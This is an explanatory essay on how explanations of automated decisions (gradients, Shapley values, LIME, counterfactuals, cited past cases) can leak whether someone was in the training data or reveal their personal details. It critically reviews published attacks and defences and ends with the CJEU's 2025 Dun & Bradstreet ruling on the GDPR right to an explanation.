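Suppose a lender's classifier combines income and missed payments into a score, then converts the score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. For an applicant with a 50% chance of approval, the curve is steep, and the explanation might be 0.75 for income and −0.25 for missed payments. For an applicant with a 99% chance, the curve is almost flat, and the two values shrink by a factor of about 25, to roughly 0.03 and −0.01.

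Training pushes the probability for each past case towards the correct answer. The classifier therefore tends to be more certain about people in the training data than about new people, and the training cases end up further from the decision boundary, the point where the decision flips. The explanations given to people in the training data are usually full of small numbers.

Shokri and colleagues summarised each explanation by its variance. They subtracted the average from every number in the explanation, squared the results and added them up. In the lender's case this gives 0.5 for the uncertain applicant and 0.0008 for the certain one. The adversary labels a record a member if its explanation's variance is below a threshold. To find a good threshold, he trains a few "shadow models" on similar data and checks which value best separates the records he trained them on from those he left out.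 With three shadow models, the attack did almost as well as with the best possible threshold.

In the lender's simple classifier, the size of the numbers in the explanation depends only on the probability, so an adversary who can see the probability learns nothing more from the explanation. The relationship is less exact in deep networks, but the experiments gave a similar result. An attack that combined the explanation with the probabilities and the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is about a record, did no better than an attack using the best of the three alone. The explanation matters most when the organisation withholds the probabilities and the loss. A lender that writes only "approved" hides how certain its classifier was, but adding a gradient explanation reveals it.

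### Overfitting and the number of inputs

Shokri and colleagues ran the attack on six datasets. For each one, they drew four separate samples, trained a network on half of each sample, and tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated this 25 times, for 100 attacks per dataset.

| Data | Inputs | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack better than guessing? |
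|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| US census | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed on the diabetic patient and census datasets, where the network was about as accurate on new records as on its training records. Even an attack that used the loss did no better than guessing there. Overfitting therefore seems necessary for the attack to work, and the attack became more accurate when the researchers trained the networks for longer. Overfitting is not sufficient, though, because the networks trained on photographs overfitted badly, but the variance differed so much from one picture to the next that membership made no visible difference.

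To isolate the effect of the number of inputs, the researchers generated artificial datasets of 20,000 records with between 1 and 10,000 inputs. Up to about 100 inputs, the size of the gradient had almost no connection with whether a record was in the training data. A connection appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, then weakened once the network could no longer learn even its training records. With few inputs, records are close together, so a new person usually resembles somebody in the training data and gets a similar explanation. With many inputs, records are far apart and the network can fit each one individually.

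A typical loan or benefits classifier uses far fewer than 1,000 inputs, which is reassuring. Rotterdam's model used 315, between the 127 in the diabetic patients' dataset and the 600 in the shoppers' dataset, but it was made of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

The attack failed completely against two other kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's answers on altered copies. Shokri and colleagues suggested that both are safe because the altered copies resemble no real person, so the classifier's behaviour on them has little to do with its training data. They considered this a flaw, arguing that if a network has memorised a record, a faithful explanation ought to reflect that. They also cited work showing that a dishonest company could recognise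 the artificial inputs that LIME and QII send to a classifier, and give fair answers only to those.

### Explanations that cite past cases

An explanation can also consist of past cases. For example, a lender might tell an applicant which five earlier borrowers most affected its decision about her. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed a method that estimates, for each past case, how the classifier's loss on the applicant would change if the lender had trained without that case, then reports the cases that make the most difference.

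A training record often strongly affects the classifier's decision about that same record. If the adversary submits a member's record, the explanation may therefore include it. Because the explanation includes only training records, the adversary needs no threshold and never mistakes a non-member for a member.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on simple models with about 2,000 training records, because the calculation requires training a new model for every record. When each explanation cited five cases, 63% of the diabetic patients and 21% of the people in the census data appeared in the explanation of their own record. With larger training sets, this share fell slowly, but the number of people exposed rose.

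Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the patients, and all of them appeared in their own explanations. In the census data, Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared in their own explanations 40% of the time, but Black people did so only 16% of the time, which was below the average. Shokri and colleagues suggest that being Black was a strong predictor of the outcome in this dataset, so the model needed to memorise fewer individual cases.

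An adversary can also collect training records he did not already have. The simplest way is to submit each cited record as a new query and collect the records cited in response. In the census data this soon stalled, because about 1,570 of the 2,000 records never appeared in the explanation of any other record. A second attack constructs artificial queries on which the records already found have no influence, which forces the system to cite a new one. Each record found uses up one column of the data, so the method can find about as many records as there are columns. It recovered roughly 92 records from the census data, which had 104 columns, and 1,790 of 1,800 animal photographs that a network had converted into 2,048 columns.

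Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) included these attacks in the main text of the early version and wrote that their work implied an "inevitable" conflict between explanation and privacy. By 2021 they had moved the attacks to an appendix and wrote only that the work raised the question of whether the conflict was inevitable. The softer wording seems justified, since an organisation can choose not to cite past cases.

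### Distance as a clue to membership

A counterfactual explanation reveals how far a person is from the decision boundary. Suppose the lender tells one refused applicant that she would have been approved with £3,000 more income, and another that he would have needed £12,000 more. The second applicant is further from the boundary. Because training pushes the boundary away from the people in the training data, he is slightly more likely to have been one of them.

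In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Martin Pawelczyk and two colleagues describe an attack that uses counterfactual explanations to infer who was in the training data. It labels a person a member if the distance between their data and the counterfactual exceeds a threshold. But an applicant may be far from the counterfactual simply because they earn less. Differences in people's circumstances affect this distance far more than training on their data does, so distance is a noisy clue to membership.

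In principle, the adversary could correct for this by estimating the distance to expect for someone with the same details. Shokri and colleagues describe a version of this for their own attack, in which the adversary sets a separate threshold for each record by training shadow models that include it. The adversary would need to know the person's true outcome, such as whether she repaid the loan, and earlier tests found only a slight improvement.

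Distance also depends on how the features are scaled. Someone must decide whether a £1,000 difference in income counts as further than one missed payment, and that choice affects how well the attack works.

Pawelczyk and colleagues got their best result from the home-loan attack described earlier, which had a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a town of 100,000 people, including 1,000 whose records were in the training data, the attack would flag about 51 of those 1,000 and 990 others.

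The attack is more useful against someone the adversary already suspects. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 5.13, the ratio of the two rates, so the conclusion depends on the starting estimate:

| Chance of membership before the attack | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

An employer who thought there was an even chance that an applicant had borrowed from the bank could become fairly sure of it if the attack flagged the applicant. But the attack flags only about one in twenty of the people in the training data, so the employer would usually get no flag and learn almost nothing.

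### A stronger result from brain recordings

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, reported a much larger effect. They trained a neural network on brainwave (EEG) readings to predict whether a person's eyes were open or closed, using a dataset of 14,980 readings with 14 inputs each. Their attack used shadow models to learn how the network responds to readings that were in its training data and readings that were not. The attack was 58% accurate at telling the two apart when given only the network's probabilities, and 77% accurate when also given counterfactuals.

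The attack's precision rose only from 70% to 71%. As with the simplified copies that Naretto and colleagues tested, the attack may have labelled more records as members without its labels becoming more reliable. Another result supports this reading. When the researchers trained the network with differential privacy at ε = 1, the attack without counterfactuals was only 26% accurate. This would be very strange in a balanced test, because the adversary could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time.

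The figures would make sense if most of the readings in the test were members. The network trained on 45% of the data, and the researchers kept 10% for validation. If they tested the attack on those two groups, 82% of the readings were members. An attack that labelled readings as members at random would then be 26% accurate if it labelled 12% of them, 58% accurate if it labelled 63%, and 77% accurate if it labelled 92%.

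Random picking would also explain the precision. The paper's recall figures are the same as its accuracy figures, which happens when software averages the results for members and non-members, weighted by group size. Random picking would then have a precision of about 70%, however many readings the attack labelled. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and the attack may have done better than chance, but the rise from 58% to 77% is not good evidence that counterfactuals made membership easier to detect.

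### Separating the explanation from the attack

Even a real improvement in an attack may have little to do with the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the attack with one by the same adversary, with the same knowledge and number of queries but no explanation. Many studies change the attack when they add the explanation, so readers cannot tell which change produced the gain.

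*Please Tell Me More* (2024), by Han Liu and three colleagues, describes an attack that uses explanations to infer whether a picture was in an image classifier's training data. The attacker first obtains an explanation showing which parts of the picture mattered most. He hides those parts a little at a time, recording how far the classifier's confidence falls, then repeats the process starting with the least important parts. Finally, he gives both series of figures, along with the loss, to a second classifier that he has trained on shadow models.

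The attack works because a network often relies on memorised details to recognise a training picture, so its confidence collapses when those details are hidden. In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) hid the most important 20% of each picture and measured how much a network's predictions changed. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the change averaged 4.6 for pictures in the training data and 3.8 for other pictures.

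Han Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their attack made it succeed. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its gain over earlier attacks depended on both the explanation and the new procedure of repeated queries. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of that gain. An organisation could also weaken the attack by limiting queries.

Withdrawing the explanation may help less than it seems to. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an adversary with enough queries can build an explanation from the classifier's answers. The adversary could, for instance, hide each part of a picture in turn and note when the answer changes.

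The need for repeated queries makes most transparency reports harder to exploit. A lender sends one letter per application, so an adversary would have to submit dozens of nearly identical applications using the target's details. The employer with access to the debt charity's online tool could make repeated queries much more easily.

### DeepLeak

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) address part of the objection in *DeepLeak* by giving their attack only the explanation, without the decision or the probabilities, so any success must come from the explanation. This is the relevant test for an organisation that publishes explanations and withholds probabilities. It does not show how much an explanation adds for an adversary who can already see the probabilities.

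They tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images, including photographs of German traffic signs. They say in their summary that standard settings leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work reported, but the individual comparisons vary far more than that. The table gives some of the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would also score 0.1%. The 2021 attack is by Shokri and colleagues, and the 2024 attack is by Han Liu and colleagues. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Grad-CAM highlights the regions that most affected a network's last layers.

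| Explanation method and images | 2021 attack | 2024 attack | DeepLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10 categories | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| LIME, 10 categories | 0.1% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| LIME, 100 categories | 0.4% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM, 100 categories | 0.6% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| Integrated gradients, traffic signs | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.5% |

SmoothGrad and LIME seemed immune in 2021, but in the later tests they leak information about who was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues had thought that better attacks might succeed, though they did not expect them to. An organisation that chooses an explanation method because no known attack works on it runs the same risk that a later attack will.

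At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a low base rate is less of an obstacle. In the town of 100,000 people with 1,000 members, the DeepLeak attack on SmoothGrad would flag about 104 members and 99 others, so about half its flags would be right. The attack on integrated gradients would flag 435 members and 99 others. These results are for images, though, and nobody has shown that an explanation of a loan or benefits decision leaks as much.

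Some of the gain comes from assumptions that favor the attacker. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack from 20 random starting points and kept the best. They also gave the attacker some of the real training pictures. When they used separate pictures instead, the rate fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but it changed little or rose for most other methods.

When the researchers built shadow models in the usual way, with members and non-members from the same source, the rates were between 0.07% and 0.52%, close to guessing. The rates rose to those in the table when the researchers took the non-members from a different source. An attack trained this way could partly learn to recognise where a picture came from, which is easier than detecting whether the network trained on it. That clue would not exist in a town where everybody's data comes from the same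 kind of application form.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the leak without retraining the classifier. Many methods have adjustable settings, such as the size of the patch hidden at each step, and they used a program to search for settings that leaked less. For methods without settings, they capped extreme values, set small ones to zero and added random noise. Across the methods, these changes cut the true-positive rate by 46.5% to 95%.

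The researchers report that the protected explanations lost 3.3% of their usefulness on average and 8.4% at most. But they measured usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly. An explanation that showed the same pattern for every picture would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. They considered measuring how well an explanation predicts the network's behaviour, but rejected that measure because its scale varied wildly between methods. The result therefore shows that the protected explanations are stable, but not whether they are still accurate.

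The protection was also uneven. Before the changes, the attack identified the most members, 43% to 81%, when it used Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a short "if these features are present" rule. Afterwards it still identified 14% of members on one set of images and 20% on another. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the changes come with no formal guarantee, so a new attack could undo some of the benefit.

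### TIER

Sharma and colleagues tried to remove the difference between members and non-members during training. Their method, called TIER, is a defence against the attack by Han Liu and colleagues, and it makes the network practise on the adversary's procedure. For each training picture, the program calculates a gradient explanation, hides the most important 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture, and checks how the network responds. It then adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

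total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (change in predictions + β × unevenness of the falls in confidence)

The first penalty discourages the network from changing its answer when a few details disappear. The second discourages its confidence from dropping sharply for some pictures but not others. The weights of the penalties are λ and β. The network trains normally for the first five rounds to learn the basic task.

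The researchers tested TIER on five sets of images and seven explanation methods. They reported the attack's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of members and non-members it labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored between 0.62 and 0.87 without TIER and between 0.52 and 0.60 with it.

Sharma and colleagues also reported true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but these are much less reliable. Without the defence, the attack identified between 12% and 37% of members in the traffic-sign data, and at most 1.4% in the photographs with 100 categories. Ben Hmida and colleagues found almost the opposite with the same attack, about 2% or less for traffic signs and 16% for the 100 categories. The two teams used different amounts of data and some different networks. Sharma and colleagues also had only 600 traffic-sign records to test the attack on, about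 half of them non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one non-member.

TIER reduced accuracy on new pictures from 84% to 77% for the 10 categories and from 48% to 42% for the 100 categories, but by only one percentage point for traffic signs. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy far more. Even at ε = 100, which offers almost no formal protection, accuracy on the 100 categories fell to 14%.

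Some of TIER's benefit probably comes from reducing overfitting. Before the defence, the network for the 100 categories was 100% accurate on its training pictures and 48% accurate on new ones. TIER reduced this gap from 52 points to 32. Attacks that use only the probabilities also depend on overfitting, so narrowing the gap may protect members whether or not the organisation publishes explanations. TIER may do little for a classifier that was never badly overfitted.

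It is harder to judge how much TIER degrades the explanations. Sharma and colleagues found that the protected explanations usually highlighted much the same areas as the originals. They also calculated faithfulness scores, which test whether the parts an explanation marks as important really affect the network's answer. One of these scores is a correlation with a maximum of 1. It was between −0.07 and 0.04 with TIER and no higher than 0.11 without it, so the original explanations were already a poor guide to what the network was using.

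## Explanations that reveal the person they are written for

An adversary needs a person's record to test for membership, but can sometimes work out the record from the person's explanation alone, even if the organisation never trained its classifier on that record. The personal influence report of 2016 had this weakness, because a reader could tell from one number in it whether the applicant could lift the weight.

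### Working out an income from two applications

Suppose a lender's classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the lender explains each decision with Shapley values. Shapley values average over every order of replacing the inputs, but in this classifier the order makes no difference. Replacing an applicant's income with the average income changes the total by the same amount whatever her other details are, so

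Shapley value of income = weight × (her income − average income)

An adversary can find the weight and the average by applying twice. He enters an income of £30,000 and receives −0.2, then enters £50,000 and receives +0.2. An extra £20,000 raises the value by 0.4, so the weight is 0.02 per £1,000. The value is zero halfway between the two incomes, so the average is £40,000. If he later sees a stranger's report with −0.4 for income, she must earn £20,000, which is £20,000 less than the average.

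If he changes every input between the two applications, he learns all the other weights and averages. He can then work out 14 facts about the stranger from a report with 14 Shapley values, except where a weight is zero and everyone gets the same value. He may not need to apply, because two customers can get the same information by comparing their letters and incomes.

In *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese paper from Hiroaki Kikuchi's laboratory at Meiji University, Ryotaro Toma proved a general result that an adversary with more records than the classifier has inputs can fit a formula that recovers the inputs without error from exact Shapley values.

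Many credit classifiers are close to this case, except that they convert the total into a probability. If the lender explains the total, the adversary's calculation is exact. If it explains the probability, the value for income also depends on the applicant's other details, so the calculation is only approximate.

### Why the calculation is less exact for complex classifiers

The calculation works because each extra pound counts the same for everyone. A decision tree might instead use only whether income is below £25,000. Two people below that threshold whose other details match would get the same Shapley value for income, so a report would reveal whether someone's income is below £25,000 but not the exact amount.

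In other classifiers, the effect of income depends on the other inputs. An income of £20,000 might get a value of −0.4 if the applicant has missed payments and −0.1 if she has not, so −0.4 no longer identifies a single income.

Approximation adds more error. An exact calculation for 20 inputs requires the classifier's output for over a million combinations of inputs. Commercial services therefore often estimate the values from a sample of the possible orders in which inputs can be added, so the same applicant can get slightly different figures on different days.

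Toma used a small invented dataset to illustrate how the attack becomes less exact. The adversary had five records and attacked five others, whose inputs were mostly between −2 and 2. The attack recovered every input exactly from a linear model. Against a decision tree, its average error was 0.54, compared with about 0.8 for guessing zero every time.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, estimated how much information survives the sampling error. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves, the information that a Shapley value carries about its input, measured in bits, is

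½ × log₂(variance of the values ÷ variance of the errors)

If the values vary 16 times as much as the errors, the report carries two bits, roughly enough to place someone in the right quarter of the population. The information falls to zero only when the errors account for all the variation, at which point the values explain nothing. In a 2024 revision, Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem that had motivated the attack, because its proof contained an error, but the attack did not depend on the theorem.

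### Tests on commercial explanation services

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They trained neural networks, support-vector machines, random forests and boosted trees on six public datasets, including census records, credit card customers and hospital patients. They reserved a fifth of each dataset for the adversary and attacked the explanations of another fifth. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of that input's range, or about seven years for ages between 17 and 90.

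The first adversary has real records similar to the victims'. He submits them to the service, collects the explanations, and trains a small neural network to turn Shapley values back into inputs. With 100 queries, his guesses missed the true values by about 10% of their range on average. More queries helped little. For a neural network trained on the credit card data, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the error by only about three percentage points.

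Whether an error of 10% is good depends on how well someone could guess without the report. In one test on the census data, the attack's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for copying the details of a random person. Always guessing the median of each input would be better than random copying, but it can at best halve the error, to 0.097. The attack was therefore better than any fixed guess, though perhaps not by much.

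The second adversary knows nothing about the population. He submits random inputs and, for each value in the victim's report, finds at least 30 random inputs that produced similar values. He uses their average as his estimate, or makes no estimate if they are too spread out. Luo and colleagues say that with 100 queries he can recover at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. Their success rate counts every input he estimates, however inaccurately. With 100 queries, it ranged from 28% for a random forest on the hospital data to 95% for a neural network on insurance data.

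Both attacks generally worked less well on random forests and boosted trees, because these models' outputs change in irregular jumps. On the insurance data, the second adversary gave answers for 95% of inputs to the neural network but only about 31% of inputs to the two tree models.

Both attacks worked best on the inputs that mattered most to the decision. In the credit card data, the first adversary's error was 0.064 for the input most closely correlated with the classifier's output and 0.281 for one barely correlated with it. If income was the main reason for a refusal, an outsider can probably recover income from the report more accurately than any other input.

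The evidence on LIME explanations is mixed. Luo and colleagues' attack on them had an error of 0.188, barely better than copying a random person's values. Toma ran a similar attack on census, bank and credit card data, and counted an input as recovered if the category was right or the number was close enough. With 100 records, the adversary recovered 65% of the inputs from Shapley values and 62% from LIME. With 1,600 records, it recovered 77% from Shapley values and 83% from LIME. In March 2024 Toma and Kikuchi published a technical report on the same comparison, *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics LIME and Shapley Values*.

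Toma's percentages include many easy answers, because most people in the census data have no capital gains and were born in the United States. An attack scores well on those columns by giving the most common value. The attack still beat random guessing in nearly all of Toma's tests, so an organisation should not rely on either method being safe.

### Inferring race and sex from other inputs

An explanation may also reveal information that the classifier never received. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained neural networks on census records and on data about Florida defendants, credit card customers and law students, and explained the networks' decisions with four methods. They gave an adversary 15% of each dataset, including the race and sex of everyone in that share, to train a second classifier that guesses race or sex from an explanation.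 They tested this classifier on another 15%.

At first, the network's inputs included race and sex. For the Florida defendants, the attack identified race with a precision and recall (the share of the target group it found) of at least 94%, compared with 67% precision and 72% recall for an attack that used only the network's probabilities. The explanation contains a separate figure for race, and race had only two values in this test, so even an imprecise figure was enough to tell them apart.

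Duddu and Boutet then removed race and sex from the training data and the inputs. The attack still had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, of 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. They concluded that removing a sensitive attribute does not stop explanations from revealing it. Their own figures for an attack that sees only the network's probabilities make this result look much weaker:

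| Data | Race, from explanations | Race, from probabilities | Sex, from explanations | Sex, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Florida defendants | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Credit card customers | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |
| Law students | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |

The explanations did clearly better only on the census data. The scores are also high partly because the groups are unequal. If 60% of the credit card customers are of one sex, as the precision figures suggest, an attack that guesses that sex for everyone has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. The attack on explanations scored slightly lower.

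The best evidence of a leak is for sex in the census data. Labelling everybody male would be right about two-thirds of the time, because that is the share of men in the data. When the attack put someone in the target group, it was right 78% to 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the records include a relationship column with the values "husband" and "wife". An explanation that gives the contribution of that column may show whether the person is a husband or a wife.

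Duddu and Boutet argued that the attack does more than exploit ordinary correlations, because race and sex were barely correlated with the other inputs or the outcome. They took this as a sign that the network had memorised private information. But a network cannot memorise an attribute it never received, so anything its explanations reveal about race or sex must come through related inputs. Datta and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.2 between gender and a classifier's decisions on US census data, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations that Duddu and Boutet reported.

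An adversary who already knows someone's occupation, marital status and other inputs can guess her sex about as well without the explanation as with it. The explanation helps an adversary who has the report but little other information about her.

### Who might have someone else's report

The adversary can learn how a service turns inputs into explanations by using it himself, but he has to get the victim's report another way. Oksuz and colleagues call this secondary disclosure and argue that organisations should treat a report as sensitive data in its own right. The report may be harmless until someone other than the applicant sees it.

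Luo and colleagues point out that a customer might post a report on social media. A company might send thousands of explanations to an outside contractor, who checks them for bias or for signs that the classifier is out of date. Either might send explanations unencrypted, thinking that a list of contributions reveals nothing. Someone could also intercept a message or break into the lender's files.

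European data protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a report addressed to a named applicant is personal data whether or not anyone can recover her income from it. A batch of reports is harder to classify once the company has removed the names. If the contractor can recover age, occupation and income from each report, the batch resembles the nameless rows in Rotterdam's file, and a few outside facts may be enough to identify someone.

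An employer or landlord might ask for the report, and the applicant could hand it over without realising that it discloses her income. A landlord who can get the report could usually demand a payslip as well, so the greater danger is probably from inputs he would not have thought to ask about, such as a past debt or a period on sickness benefit. The lender could give her a separate letter that confirms the decision without explaining it, although the landlord could still insist on the full report.

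### What to show in a report

Some explanation tools, including IBM's demonstration and the widely used SHAP library, print the applicant's details next to the contributions. An adversary who sees this output can read the details directly. Leaving them off is sensible, but the two-application calculation shows that this may not be enough to protect them.

Rounding helps in some cases. If the lender rounds to one decimal place, −0.4 could be anything from −0.45 to −0.35, so the stranger's income is between £17,500 and £22,500. Replacing numbers with words widens the range, but if "a large negative effect" means −0.3 or below, it still reveals that she earns no more than £25,000.

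Luo and colleagues tested rounding each Shapley value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels. This weakened the adversary who works on one input at a time, but made little difference to the one with real records, who uses all the values together. Even with only five levels, 14 inputs give about six billion possible reports, so two people rarely get the same one.

A lender could instead show only the few inputs that matter most. In Luo and colleagues' tests on the census data, the adversary's average error was 0.082 when the report included the most important fifth of the inputs and 0.091 when it included them all, so the adversary learned fewer facts but learned them at least as accurately. Showing fewer inputs is still worthwhile, because an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her rarely needs the contribution of every input.

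Leaving out one sensitive input may not hide it, however. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the output for the typical values. Suppose the lender discloses that the applicant's probability of approval was 0.3, the typical probability is 0.6, and all the contributions except one add up to −0.1. The missing contribution must be −0.2. To prevent this, the lender has to omit several inputs or withhold the probability.

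Counterfactual explanations need similar care. If a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and tells an applicant that she needed £3,000 more, anyone who knows the rule can tell that she earns £27,000.

As with the personal influence report, noise large enough to hide an applicant's details would make the explanation useless to her. For this reason, Luo and colleagues reject differential privacy for explanations of single decisions.

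In *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (October 2024), Toma and Kikuchi tested a less demanding use of noise. They attacked explanations from the method of Patel and colleagues, whose guarantee covers the dataset behind an explanation but not the person it is for. On census data, the noise made the attack less successful, but the attack still beat random guessing at every ε they tried. The explanations also became poor. For a film review containing the words "awful" and "worst", the version without noise correctly identified both as negative, but the version at ε = 10 did not.

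*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) compares three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack: replacing the training data with synthetic records, training the classifier with differential privacy, and adding noise to the finished explanations. In the best case, the defences reduced the risk by 49% without damaging the classifier or the explanations. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline for how well an attacker could do by guessing. The first two defences mainly protect people in the training data, who are not the target of this attack.

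### Keeping and deleting reports

No wording of the report removes the risk, because an explanation that fits one applicant has to depend on her details. The organisation can still control who sees its own copy. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting reports, restricting them to staff who need them, logging who opens them and deleting them after a fixed time. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend role-based access, monitoring and limits on queries. Query limits give little protection for a linear classifier, since two applications are enough.

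Luo and colleagues go further and suggest that people should have a right to have explanations about them erased. Erasure would remove the lender's copy and any copy held by a contractor who complied, but not a screenshot someone else had saved.

A saved report can become harder to exploit when the lender retrains its classifier, because an adversary who applies afterwards learns the new weights, which may give the wrong income for an old report. He could still use the old weights if he had collected explanations before the change, or if former customers shared their old letters and the details behind them.

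## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on explaining a credit score

A lender in the EU cannot avoid these risks by refusing to explain its decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). One problem in the case was that the customer might need other people's data to check the explanation of her own credit score.

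### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind its assessment.

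D&B went to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell CK no more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that D&B had broken the GDPR because CK could not understand from this information how it had arrived at her score. The court held that D&B should at least have given better reasons for not telling her more.

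That decision became final, but D&B sent CK no new information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless found that the company had met its obligation. CK then took her case to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges there noticed that the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

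In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what D&B had to disclose. The CJEU suspended the case until it had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA ruling held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A customer can therefore demand an explanation from the credit agency, even if a phone operator or bank sent the refusal.

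### What the expert wanted disclosed

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine the minimum that D&B had to tell CK. The expert listed four things: the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula behind the score; the value D&B gave her for each factor; and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To see what each of these adds, suppose a credit agency gives 10 points to people under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 49, and 30 points to anyone older. It adds 0, 3 or 6 points for the person's neighbourhood and 0 or 1 for sex, and a phone operator accepts anyone with at least 30 points. The operator refuses a 42-year-old woman who scores 24. From the expert's first three items, she would learn which data the agency used, that it adds the points together, and that hers were 20, 3 and 1. Without the intervals,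 she would know how many points she gets for being 42 but not whether she would get more at 52.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that this information was true, which would require D&B to give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after her own.

### Why the check needs other people's data

A customer who sees only her own score cannot detect a false rule. If a 42-year-old woman scored 24, the agency could tell her that she got 12 points for age, 8 for her neighbourhood and 4 for sex, having chosen these numbers afterwards to fit her score. But a false rule that fits her will usually give wrong scores for other people. If someone of the same age and sex in the same neighbourhood scored 31, the agency must be using something it has not disclosed.

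This check works only if the customer knows the other people's ages, neighbourhoods and sexes as well as their scores. The judgment does not specify whether the expert's list would include these details. If it did, the list would carry the same risk as the nameless rows in Rotterdam's file.

A list of scores alone would be a much weaker check. The customer could see whether every score was possible under the stated rule (in the example, nobody can score 25), but a false rule could still pass.

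Disclosing only the scores would not fully protect the other people either. In the example, each score can arise in only one way, so anyone who has the formula can tell that a score of 24 belongs to someone aged 30 to 49, in a middle-ranking neighbourhood, of the sex that earns one point. There are only 18 possible combinations, so nobody would stand out in a long list. But a real score may use far more factors, and if the list also gave the date of each score, someone who knew when a neighbour had applied for a phone contract could narrow the neighbour's score down to a few entries.

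The Vienna court saw this conflict and asked whether D&B could show the other people's data only to an authority or court, which would check the explanation on CK's behalf, or whether CK should receive the data in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions entitle people to "useful" information, the Romanian version to "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress the information's importance. The English word "meaningful" can imply both that the information is intelligible and that it is worth having. The judges held that all these meanings apply together. They also read "logic" broadly, to cover the procedure and principles by which an organisation uses personal data to reach a result.

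The CJEU then considered the purpose of the information. Someone who receives a fully automated decision that a company needed for a contract, or to which the person consented, has the right to give their view, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. People can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The GDPR mentions a right to "obtain an explanation" only in its preamble, but the court held that the right of access includes "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and why it produced its result.

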